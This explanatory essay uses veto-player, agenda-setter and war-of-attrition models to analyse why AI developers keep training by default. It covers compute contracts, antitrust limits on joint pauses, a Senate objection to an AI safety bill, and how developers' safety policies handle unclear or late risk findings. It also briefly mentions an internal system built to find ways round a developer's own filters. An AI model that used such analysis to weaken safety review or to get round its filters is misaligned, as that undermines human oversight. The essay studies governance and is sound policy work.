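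Waiting to launch isn't necessarily safe either. In the experiment, parents who refused a vaccine were also waiting, and their caution raised the child's risk of death. If a company delays a model that would find dangerous software flaws before attackers do, people can easily overlook the harm from those flaws because nobody at the company caused it.

Both biases also make a hold attractive. OpenAI's hold on its largest planned run in August 2026 may have been a sound judgement about risk, because larger runs can produce more capable models. But a group that was uncomfortable both stopping old work and starting new work would have made the same choice. Easy agreement on a hold is therefore weak evidence that it is safe, and the most dangerous system may already be running.

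## Who gains when nothing is decided?

When a group decides nothing, the people who prefer the default gain, and they don't have to win an argument to get it. A director who wants a training run to continue can be content with a tied vote if the run continues in the meantime. That director may have no bias towards the status quo and may simply like where it leads. People can also gain from a default they dislike. Somebody who controls which proposals reach a vote can use a bad default to win support for an offer that the others would normally refuse. Somebody who loses little by waiting can hold out until the others give in.

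### Why extra vetoes leave fewer options

A veto player is a person or body whose agreement a group needs to change the status quo. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, George Tsebelis (1995) used the idea to compare governments, where a president, a chamber of parliament or a party in a coalition may each hold a veto. He argued that change becomes less likely as the number of veto players rises, as their views move apart, and as the members of each body become more united. Unity matters because a body that votes by majority has more ways to form a majority when its members differ.

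Suppose a company must decide how many weeks of extra safety testing to give a model before release, and the default is none. Each person whose agreement is required will accept any number of weeks that is at least as close to their ideal as the default is. The head of safety wants 8 weeks and would accept up to 16, because 16 is as far from 8 as 0 is. The head of product wants 3 weeks and would accept up to 6. If both must agree, they can settle on anything up to 6 weeks. If the finance chief, who wants no extra testing, must also agree, the three can't agree on any. The company then releases the model without extra testing, although two of the three wanted at least 3 weeks.

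The distance between the players matters more here than how many there are. An engineer who wanted 5 weeks would accept up to 10, so giving the engineer a veto alongside the heads of safety and product would rule out nothing those two could agree on. The default matters too. If it were 26 weeks, even the finance chief and the head of safety would both prefer any shorter period. A default that everybody dislikes is therefore easy to replace, but that doesn't determine what replaces it. *Veto players in presidential regimes* says that models of this kind, when they cover several issues at once, predict how likely a change is rather than which change will follow. Predicting which change will follow also requires knowing who makes the proposals.

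### One final offer

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an extreme case, in which one person makes the only proposal. This "agenda setter" might be a school superintendent who wants the largest budget that local voters will approve. The voters can only say yes or no. If they say no, the budget falls back to an amount set by law, which the superintendent can't change. Bargaining theorists call such a fallback the reversion point.

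In a simple example, the deciding voter wants to spend $10 million and dislikes spending too much and too little equally. If a "no" leaves the schools with nothing, that voter will approve anything up to $20 million. If a "no" leaves them with $6 million, the voter will approve at most $14 million. Taxpayers save $6 million because the superintendent can spend some money without asking them. Romer and Rosenthal describe this kind of result as seemingly perverse. It happens because voters will accept more spending to avoid a worse default.

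A chief executive who wants no further testing of a model is in the same position as the superintendent, except that the chief executive wants less rather than more. Suppose the chief executive makes the board one final offer. The pivotal member, whose vote decides whether the offer gets a majority, wants 8 more weeks of testing and will accept any offer at least as close to 8 weeks as the default is.

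| Default if the board refuses (weeks) | Distance from 8 | Offers the member accepts | Chief executive's best offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 to 16 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 to 12 | 4 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 only | 8 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 to 12 | 4 |
| 16 | 8 | 0 to 16 | 0 |
| 26 | 18 | 0 to 26 | 0 |

The resulting testing period is 8 weeks minus the difference between the default and 8 weeks, with a minimum of zero. The pivotal member gets 8 weeks of testing only if the default is exactly 8. Each week added to the default beyond that removes a week of actual testing, until none is left at 16.

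A default of 26 weeks of testing produces the same result as having no safeguard, even though it appears to be the strictest option in the table. The pivotal member prefers 8 weeks. No testing is 8 weeks below that preference and 26 weeks is 18 above it, so the chief executive can propose no testing and still win the vote. If the board wants to restrain the chief executive, it should choose a default that its pivotal member would accept.

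### When a strict default still works

Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, acknowledged that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". For example, it assumes that the chief executive knows exactly what the pivotal member will accept. Suppose instead that the default is 26 weeks of delay, and the chief executive thinks there is a 20% chance that the member will reject an offer of no testing but is sure that the member will accept 4 weeks. Offering no testing then means an expected delay of 5.2 weeks, so 4 weeks is the better offer. A very strict default can therefore do some good when the chief executive is unsure of the board, because the chief executive would lose most from a refusal.

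The result also changes if the member cares more about too little testing than about too much, as a director who worries about a catastrophe may well do. If each missing week counted three times as heavily as each surplus week, a default of 26 weeks would produce 2 weeks of testing, and a default of 12 weeks would produce nearly 7. The 12-week default would still protect such a director better than the 26-week one.

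The chief executive's offer must also be the only one. If the pivotal member could put 8 weeks to a vote, the threat would fail. It would also fail if everybody expected the company to waive the 26 weeks as soon as they became inconvenient. In later models that let a group reopen its decision, control over proposals is worth less, but a proposer can also exploit a series of votes by asking for a lot first and for less if that fails. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, examined such sequences, along with uncertainty about who will turn out to vote.

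Oregon's school budgets offer some evidence from outside the model. When Romer and Rosenthal were writing, a school district there needed voters' approval to levy more than a legal maximum, which was set by a base tied to the district's 1916 spending that grew by 6% a year. Two districts with the same needs in the 1970s could therefore face very different defaults. Before 1987 the default was often very low or zero. Oregon then introduced a "safety net" that let a district spend at least as much as the year before if its voters said no, without adjusting for inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this sharply limited districts' ability to use the default as a threat to win approval for large budgets. Two of the three researchers had devised the original theory, and school district voters differ from company directors in many ways, but the change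 went in the direction the theory predicts.

### Who can afford to wait

In practice, people can usually refuse an offer and keep arguing. Each side then waits for the other to give in, which economists call a war of attrition. In 1991 Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen used this idea to explain why governments put off repairing their finances even when everybody can see that delay makes the problem worse. Somebody has to bear the larger share of the tax rises, and each group hopes another will. No group knows how much the delay is hurting the others, so each has a reason to hold on a little longer. The group hurt most by waiting gives in first and accepts terms it could have had at the start. The wait tends to be longer when the shares are more unequal.

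In a war of attrition, waiting another week is worthwhile if the expected gain exceeds the cost. The expected gain is the chance that the other side gives in that week, multiplied by the difference between winning and conceding. On the board split three to three over a training run, suppose the members who want to continue value winning at $100 million more than conceding. If the run stops during the argument, the idle chips cost about $24 million a week, at the prices in the earlier weekend-pause example. Those members should then hold out only if they see more than a 24% chance that their opponents will give in that week. If the run continues during the argument, waiting costs them almost nothing, and even a 1% chance is enough.

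When the run continues by default, each week of argument hurts the board members who want to stop it, because the model grows more capable and, in their view, more dangerous. They may accept a weak compromise, such as a few extra tests, just to get something in place. If the run paused by default instead, the members who want to continue would be in a hurry, even if nobody on the board had changed their mind about the risk. The side that loses more by waiting is the one that concedes, and it may have the better argument.

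A hold can make the contest last longer. If the company's existing models keep earning money and no new model is adding to the danger, neither side has much reason to hurry. The delay is useful if the board is waiting for a test result that will settle the question. If the members want different things, the stall could go on for months, unless the company has agreed in advance on a way to end a deadlock, as some joint ventures do in their contracts.

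### Why people resist a temporary change

A decision often becomes the default for the next one. If a board pauses a run without saying when the pause ends, the run stays paused until the board votes to restart it, so a director voting on the pause also has to consider that later vote. In *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (2016), the economists Wioletta Dziuda and Antoine Loeper showed that this kind of repeated bargaining makes disagreements worse. People with very similar preferences can act as if their preferences were very different, and if they care enough about the future, they may stop agreeing to any change at all.

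Suppose two directors must both consent to any change, and a test of the model has just gone badly. Both believe a month's pause would be worth $10 million, net of its cost. But one sees a 50% chance that the other will refuse to restart even after a clean test, and that refusal would cost $30 million. The expected loss of $15 million exceeds the $10 million gain, so this director votes against a pause that both think is right for the month. If the run were already paused, the more cautious director would have a similar reason to oppose a short restart, because it might be hard to end.

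Both directors are protecting their position in the next argument, which is different from status quo bias as psychologists define it. A pause that ended automatically on a set date would remove the first director's worry, but the cautious director might object that the run would restart before anybody had shown it to be safe.

### One objection in the US Senate

On 29 September 2026, the Democratic senator Mark Warner sought the US Senate's unanimous consent for an AI safety bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. A single objection defeats such a request (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, so the bill did not pass.

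The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models would have had to give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

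Cruz said the bill gave too much authority to the new board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He wanted federal standards to deal with the growing patchwork of state AI laws, and described AI development as a race with China. He also said Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner".

Under unanimous consent, any one of the 100 senators can block a request. If each had only a 1% chance of objecting, and they decided independently, a request would still fail about 63% of the time. Warner told the Senate that every member he had spoken to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act. Even if he was right, there may be no single law that suits them all. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had been working on a draft that included a power to block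 unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. A senator who wants strict federal rules may not want to give up state rules to get them.

The most obvious winners that day were AI developers that didn't want a federal review. They could still release models without giving a government board 45 days' access, and several of their chief executives were at the White House, signing a voluntary commitment with the president. But the default did not give Cruz everything he wanted, because the state laws stayed in force. Cruz had also been negotiating a separate AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that both said those talks were at a standstill, and that Cruz called the lack of agreement frustrating.

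This looks a little like a war of attrition. While the delay lasts, supporters of Warner's bill go without federal safety rules, and Cruz goes without a federal override of state laws. We can't tell from public statements whether either side is deliberately waiting for the other to weaken, and Cruz may just have thought it a bad bill. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored it, told reporters that the Senate should return to Washington if AI caused a "catastrophic event" before the November elections. Such an event might end the wait, because it would make further delay worse for almost everybody at once, but the harm would already have happened.

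Cruz's objection blocked a shortcut, and Warner could still try the ordinary route, though a bill can be blocked at several stages there too. PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th)* (2026) records that an earlier, narrower bill to improve the tracking of AI incidents went to the Commerce Committee in July. Cruz chairs that committee and has great influence over what it considers. A contested bill usually needs 60 senators to end debate, and it must then pass the House of Representatives. President Trump still opposed AI regulation two weeks before the objection, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Warner expected Congress to stay away until after the elections on 3 November, so the stall would last at least five weeks regardless of senators' views on the bill.

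### What vetoes protect

Cruz's warning against haste is a familiar argument for vetoes. Tsebelis notes that writers from Montesquieu to the framers of the US constitution valued a second chamber because each chamber could cancel the other's decisions. If a reviewer approves 80% of good changes and 20% of bad ones, two such reviewers who judge independently and must both agree will approve 64% of the good changes but only 4% of the bad ones. With three reviewers, the figures are about 51% and less than 1%. The extra vetoes block some good changes but a much larger share of the bad ones.

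Vetoes can also protect people from abuse of power. An official who can block AI models could use that power to punish a company for criticising the government, and requiring a judge's consent would make that harder. Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* that the difficulty of changing policy helps to explain why courts and civil servants are more independent in some countries than in others. Politicians can't easily overturn a ruling they dislike when they struggle to agree on a new law.

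A drawback of giving several parties a veto is that anyone who benefits from paralysis needs to win over only one of them. In eighteenth-century Poland, a single deputy could end a session of parliament and cancel what it had passed. Foreign powers that wanted Poland weak paid deputies to use this veto. Poland abolished it in the constitution of 1791, but its neighbours had already taken some of its territory and soon took the rest.

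A veto can only keep the default in place, so it is most useful when the default is tolerable and a bad change would be hard to undo. If three executives must all approve a model's release, any one of them can prevent a hasty launch, but if all three must also approve its withdrawal, any one of them can keep a dangerous model in use. To guard against both problems, a company could require all three to agree to a release but let any one of them order a withdrawal.

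## What makes AI developers carry on by default?

AI developers carry on by default mainly because a pause could reduce their future income and weaken their position against rivals. They have also promised to pay for enormous amounts of computing, but most of those bills stay the same whether or not they are training a model. "We're paying for the chips anyway" is therefore a weak reason for a director to vote to continue a run, and it matters less than what customers, investors and competitors might do during a pause.

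### What companies have promised to pay

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had promised to spend more than $3 trillion in the coming years. Bloomberg's count, which IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) relays in Chinese, consists of $1.3 trillion in lease payments, some on leases that run for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion in other purchases. It includes spending that has little to do with AI, such as Meta's consumer hardware, and omits existing leases and debts. The total is growing quickly. In July, The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* put Alphabet's share at about $900 billion and Meta's at about $700 billion. By October, Alphabet's had passed $1 trillion and Meta's $800 billion.

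Data-centre owners make many of these promises because they expect AI developers to rent the space. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about half of the big cloud companies' roughly $2 trillion in outstanding orders, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*.

Anthropic disclosed its side of these deals in October 2026 in its S-1, the filing a company makes with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counts at least $475 billion in promised cloud spending, and as much as $750 billion including leased chips. Many of the contracts are "take-or-pay", so the buyer pays for a minimum amount even if it uses less. An amended filing in November put the combined minimum for Google, Amazon and Microsoft at $276.2 billion, payable only as they deliver the capacity (Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks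 in $276B for three clouds*).

A pause in training affects each kind of commitment differently:

| Commitment | What a training pause changes | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Take-or-pay computing | Nothing at first, because the minimum stays due | The cloud company |
| Leases of chips and buildings | Nothing, because rent stays due | The owner, and sometimes its lenders |
| Debt | Nothing, unless the borrower misses a payment or breaks a condition | The lenders |
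| Electricity | Use falls, but a minimum charge may remain | The utility, sometimes with a regulator's consent |
| Customer contracts | Nothing while existing models stay available | Each customer |
| Launch dates | The launch may slip | Usually the company itself |
| Investors' expectations | Nothing falls due, but the share price may drop | Nobody, though whoever controls the company can accept the drop |

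### How hard it is to get out

Anthropic can end its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't put it right, according to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. A safety pause at Anthropic wouldn't meet that condition. Anthropic also has deals with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after early 2027. It expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month under these deals once it has all the capacity. Cancelling them wouldn't make a six-week pause cheaper, because Anthropic would owe about $9 billion during the notice period, and it would then lack the chips it needed to resume. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on an earlier draft of the filing, describes $161.2 billion of equipment leases linked to the chip company Broadcom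 that neither side can cancel unless the other defaults.

As suppliers, Google and Amazon could let Anthropic pay late. They own shares in it and need its orders, so they would gain little from bankrupting it. However, some of the money they have offered depends on its growth. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, subject to conditions that include revenue targets, and it can defer the part tied to those targets. Amazon's offer of up to $15 billion becomes available in stages as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Anthropic has beaten the revenue targets so far, but a pause long enough to hurt sales could cut off funds when it needed them.

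*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors that failing to meet some obligations could trigger defaults elsewhere and force it to repay debts sooner. "Default" here means a broken financial obligation. Suppose a company misses $50 million in rent and its landlord is happy to wait. If the missed rent entitles a lender to demand $5 billion at once, the lender has to agree to wait as well, which makes it a veto player.

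Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic could pause training without breaking any promise to these customers, but they may switch if a competitor releases a better model.

Withdrawing a model is riskier, though one recent case did less damage than might be expected. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most powerful models. The company couldn't sort users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide within hours, according to the essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Figures in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) show that Anthropic's revenue still grew 45% from the second quarter to the third. One of the models, Fable 5, had been on general release for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it.

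### What six weeks of idle chips would cost

A company renting 100,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour would pay $4.8 million a day, or about $202 million over six weeks. The total would be almost $900 million at the cloud price of nearly $9 per chip-hour used in the earlier example of a weekend pause, but companies that reserve chips on this scale usually pay far less. The largest developers also have more computing capacity to leave idle. Kahn puts Anthropic's spending on computing for research and development at $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Six weeks at that rate would cost about $2.3 billion, although Zinner's figures from the same filing imply a smaller bill.

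A pause costs the company the value its chips would have produced by training, minus the value they produce instead. The company owes the rent either way, so none of the totals above measures that cost. If 60,000 of the 100,000 chips moved to serving customers and 20,000 to safety tests, only 20,000 would stand idle, wasting about $40 million of rent over the six weeks.

Serving customers can even bring in more money in the short run. On Kahn's figures, Anthropic earned nearly $7 for every dollar of computing it used to serve them. This is an average, and an extra chip earns nothing without demand, but demand was plentiful in September 2026. OpenAI had paused some training runs and was turning away new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because it was short of computing power (Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). It therefore already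 had a use for at least some of the chips freed by the pause.

Switching chips from training to other work rarely goes perfectly. Engineers may need days to prepare a training cluster for customers, and safety teams may have too few people to use all the chips. Turning the chips off would save little. If each chip and its cooling used 1.4 kilowatts, at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for all 100,000 would cost about $200,000 a day, or 4% of the rent. The company might not save even that. In Ohio, one large utility makes new data centres pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, whether or not they use it.

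Delaying the next model can cost a developer more than renting the chips. If the model would earn $10 million a day in profit, the developer would forgo $420 million by launching it six weeks late, about twice the rent. Some of that profit would arrive later, but customers who had left for a rival might not come back.

### Money the company can't get back

A sunk cost is money that a company can't recover, or can't avoid paying, whatever it does next. In 1985 the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked students whether an aircraft company should spend its last $1 million of research money on a plane that radar couldn't detect, although a competitor was already selling a better one. 85% said yes when the company had already spent $9 million on the project, compared with 17% when it had spent nothing.

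A board might reason in the same way about a training run. Suppose a run has used $180 million of a $200 million budget when a test goes badly. Being able to finish the model for another $20 million is a legitimate reason to continue, which the directors can weigh against the danger, but the $180 million already spent is not a reason. A pause doesn't waste that money either, since the run can resume from a checkpoint. To catch the mistake, it can help the directors to ask whether they would approve the run today if somebody else had paid for the first 90%.

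Fixed payments are a good reason to continue if a pause would leave the company unable to make them. Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for its commitments. Its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, spread evenly over the contracts, would come to about $34 billion a year, or $4 billion every six weeks. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand. That would cover those minimums for nearly four years without any income, though wages, leases and SpaceXAI's bills would use it up much sooner. The company would also keep earning money from its existing models, so a pause of a few weeks would not threaten its survival, though a pause of several years might.

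### What investors expect

A pause could cost an AI developer far more in company value than in chip rent. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites an estimate that this valuation makes sense only if the company's revenue reaches $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. To get there, revenue would have to grow by roughly 50 to 60% a year from its third-quarter pace. If a six-week pause delayed that growth by six weeks, revenue in 2030 would be about 5% lower. A 5% fall in the company's value would be about $48 billion, more than 200 times the $202 million in chip rent. Moving chips to other work wouldn't prevent that loss if investors thought the company had fallen behind for good.

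The loss would probably be smaller than this sum, because existing models would keep earning money during a training pause. Investors might also welcome a pause that avoided a disaster. The company doesn't owe investors for a fall in the value of its shares, but managers have reasons to care about one, because employees often own shares and the company may want to sell more.

A stock-market listing adds regular pressure because investors will ask each quarter about any delayed model. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and that their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Mowshowitz reads the filing as also saying that Anthropic will slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort, which would signal to investors that a long pause by Anthropic alone is unlikely.

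Anthropic could still choose to pause. It is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh its stated mission alongside shareholders' returns, and its founders keep extensive control through a special share. If they wanted to pause, outside shareholders would struggle to stop them. It is disputed whether they would want to. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concerns, and that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Amodei responds to such criticism by saying that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or parts of its lead for its mission. The company's loss of a $200 million Pentagon contract, after it refused to give the military unrestricted use of its models, is some evidence for this.

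Its valuation rose anyway, from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that markets reward this sort of restraint because outsiders can see it, but nobody notices when a company decides not to train a model. That is less true if the company announces its pause, as OpenAI did later that year.

### Rivals, and the law on stopping together

A developer would still fear falling behind its rivals even if it rented its chips by the hour and had spent nothing on the run. When Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to pause, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead". Some developers also fear that pausing alone would give the lead to less careful companies, but the commercial worry is enough to keep them going. An agreement among rivals to pause together might remove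 that worry. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the possibility of such an agreement with his staff in September 2026.

An agreement between AI developers to pause training could break antitrust law. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat an agreement between competitors simply to limit output as illegal without weighing its benefits. A joint six-week pause in training could look like a limit on output, or at least on innovation. Companies that lose a private lawsuit may have to pay three times the damage they caused.

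Antitrust authorities have taken action against car makers over agreements to hold back technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American manufacturers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the arrangement.

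Those companies held back something that would have reduced harm, while AI developers would be holding back something they thought might cause harm. A judge might recognise that difference, but good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe engineering. The court held that a defendant can't justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

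Developers have safer options. Each can pause on its own, provided it hasn't secretly arranged this with the others. They can share findings about a specific danger or agree on how to test for it, because courts are more likely to weigh the benefits of a narrow safety standard. They can also jointly ask Congress to require a pause. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, but neither its answer nor encouragement from the White House stops private parties from suing. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld oil companies' convictions for fixing prices, even though the companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme. Developers that signed a voluntary commitment with the president in September 2026 can't assume it would protect a joint pause.

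Companies are therefore legally free to stop alone, but they fear doing so. Agreeing to stop together would ease that fear, but the law makes such an agreement risky. Resolving this through lawyers or Congress takes time, and each company keeps training in the meantime unless it has decided otherwise.

### How binding is the momentum?

OpenAI paused training for two weeks in 2026, and Anthropic delayed some of its own training. Both companies slowed down while their computing contracts were in place. This counts against a literal reading of *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, which had claimed in June, before the pauses, that such contracts "force the trajectory".

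These cases are weaker evidence about longer or more complete stops. OpenAI kept smaller runs going, and after it restricted Astra, other models used most of the freed chips. Companies also choose when to pause, so these cases may show only that they stop when doing so does little harm to their business. In September 2026 customers wanted more computing than OpenAI could supply. If demand had been weak, the freed chips would have earned little, and the company would have been counting on its next model to win customers back. A short pause would then have been harder to accept, even with the same contracts and danger.

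## What do developers' safety policies say when a risk finding is unclear or late?

AI developers' safety policies mostly cover what the developers will do once they have found a danger, and contain much less about findings that are unclear, late or disputed. These policies are published rules for assessing severe risks and deciding whether to train or deploy a model, so they are the natural place for a default that could withstand commercial pressure to continue. In 2025, Anthropic had such a default for unclear findings. If it couldn't show that a model was well below a danger threshold, it had to protect the model as if the model had crossed that threshold. Anthropic dropped this rule in February 2026, and its current policy has no clause that stops work when a report is late or the approvers disagree.

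### When a failed proof counted as a danger

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to compare its more capable models with a list of danger thresholds. One was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Staff had to map out how attackers might use the model, test a version without its safety training, and show that researchers with an attacker's resources couldn't get dangerous help from it. They also had to forecast how much the results might worsen before the next tests. If all this made a convincing case that the model was below the threshold, Anthropic could keep its ordinary protections, called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). Otherwise it would "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold and apply the stricter ASL-3 protections against misuse and theft.

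This put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to carry on as before. Suppose a company treats a claim as shown only when staff are 90% sure of it, and staff think there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. If protections apply only once staff have shown that the model crossed, they don't apply here. If protections apply unless staff have shown that it didn't cross, they do apply, because staff are only 70% sure that it didn't. The two rules give different results whenever the probability of crossing is between 10% and 90%. Anthropic expected models to fall into this range, and said it might be unable to rule out a risk for "a substantial period" before a model was demonstrably close to the threshold.

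Anthropic first applied the rule to a new model on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In one trial, participants using Opus 4 scored an average of 63% on plans for acquiring a biological weapon, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models crossed the weapons threshold. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not concluded that the model crossed it. It therefore released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, including filters for dangerous conversations about weapons and limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

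Anthropic still launched the model, but the uncertainty changed the conditions of the launch. The protections were ready, so the precaution took some effort and wrongly blocked some answers but caused no long delay. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had also made the security standard easier to meet by excluding theft by employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. It reasoned that attackers were more likely to trick the model into helping them than to steal it. That may well be right, but the revision also shows that a company can change its own standard shortly before having to meet it.

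If ASL-3 protections hadn't been ready after an unclear finding, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, could first have approved temporary measures that gave the same assurance. These might have included blocking some answers or using a weaker model for certain subjects. If those measures hadn't been good enough, Anthropic would have withdrawn the model or, if the problem was security, deleted its weights. It would also have paused the training of any equally capable model until it had met the security standard. Anthropic thought such strong restrictions "should rarely be necessary".

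### From a required proof to a published judgement

The required proof became harder to produce as the models improved. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached another of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. But it acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it liked. Two weeks later, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its safety policy, a complete rewrite.

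Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that any developer whose model crosses a threshold make a strong argument that catastrophic harm is unlikely, but Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard unless its rivals do. The company's firmest promise is to publish regular risk reports, in which it must explain whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, how much risk remains after its safeguards, and why the benefits justify that risk. If the evidence is unclear, Anthropic can report that and continue.

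The policy requires a delay in only two situations, and both depend on other companies:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. Anthropic must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

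If just one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic must try to match it but needn't delay.

Under the 2025 policy, too little evidence about Anthropic's own model led to stronger protections, while under the 2026 policy, too little evidence about a rival's model removes the duty to delay. Anthropic concedes that it often won't know enough about competitors to tell whether either situation applies. It also says that it may pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer, but if the people in charge are still considering a pause at the deadline, work continues by default.

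### When the assessment is late

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months, but does not require it to withdraw a model or halt a training run if a report is late. The first report came out in February 2026 and the second on 14 August, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The third is due by mid-February 2027.

A report published on time can still be out of date. Anthropic may describe its models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, and in August it used all 30 days. The latest full assessment could therefore be seven months old just before the next report. If the length of tasks that models can handle keeps doubling every four months, the newest models could by then handle tasks more than three times as long as the assessed models could. Anthropic partly fills this gap by publishing a separate analysis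 when it releases a significantly more capable model.

When Anthropic determines that a model it uses only internally could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The 30 days run from that determination, not from the first alarming test or the model's first day of use. If staff spend two months arguing about whether the extra risk is significant, the 30 days still won't have started, and engineers may be using the model throughout.

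Developers that missed their own deadlines have generally kept working. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after the three-month limit in its policy. It said the extra time had produced better tests, and it judged the risk minimal. It responded to the missed deadline by extending the limit to six months. A longer interval was defensible, since three days hardly matters and rushed tests can miss dangers.

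Neither xAI nor Google held back a model in 2025 because a safety document was missing. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft safety policy in February and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline in May, released its Grok 4 model in July, and published the revised policy in August. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March, about three weeks before it published the model's safety documentation. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking an international safety pledge, but Google maintained that it had kept its commitments.

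A deadline can have some effect even if nothing stops when a company misses it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal to build an internal system that could find ways round the company's filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward scheme. Anthropic aimed to finish by 1 January 2027 and did so on 6 October 2026. But this was a research project the company wanted to complete. A risk report could give it a reason to withdraw a profitable model, so it may be more tempted to finish the report late.

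### When the approvers disagree

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models. The policy doesn't cover what happens if they disagree, and it has no tie-breaker such as a casting vote or an outside expert. Read plainly, it requires both to approve, so either could block a new release. A model already in use doesn't need fresh approval, so a deadlock over its risks would leave it running.

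Anthropic needs more approvals to go ahead if its case relies heavily on comparisons with competitors, such as the argument that its model adds little danger because a rival already sells something just as risky. The board must then also approve, and so must the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in the company that chooses some of its directors. Either can block a decision that rests on an argument many companies could use to excuse almost anything. The rule also gives executives a reason to argue instead that the model's own risk is low, because that case needs only two approvals. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and so may decide which kind of case it is.

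The board and the trust now hear about ordinary decisions later than before. Version 2.2 required the two executives to tell them about a decision to deploy before going ahead, whereas under version 3.4 the executives inform them promptly after approving a risk report. But the trust can now request an outside review of a report and veto Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

Anthropic would find it hard to hide a breach of these procedures. At least 200 employees receive the complete risk report, staff can report violations anonymously, and an outside party checks about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures. These measures make a breach more likely to embarrass the company, but they don't determine what happens to a model while its approvers are arguing.

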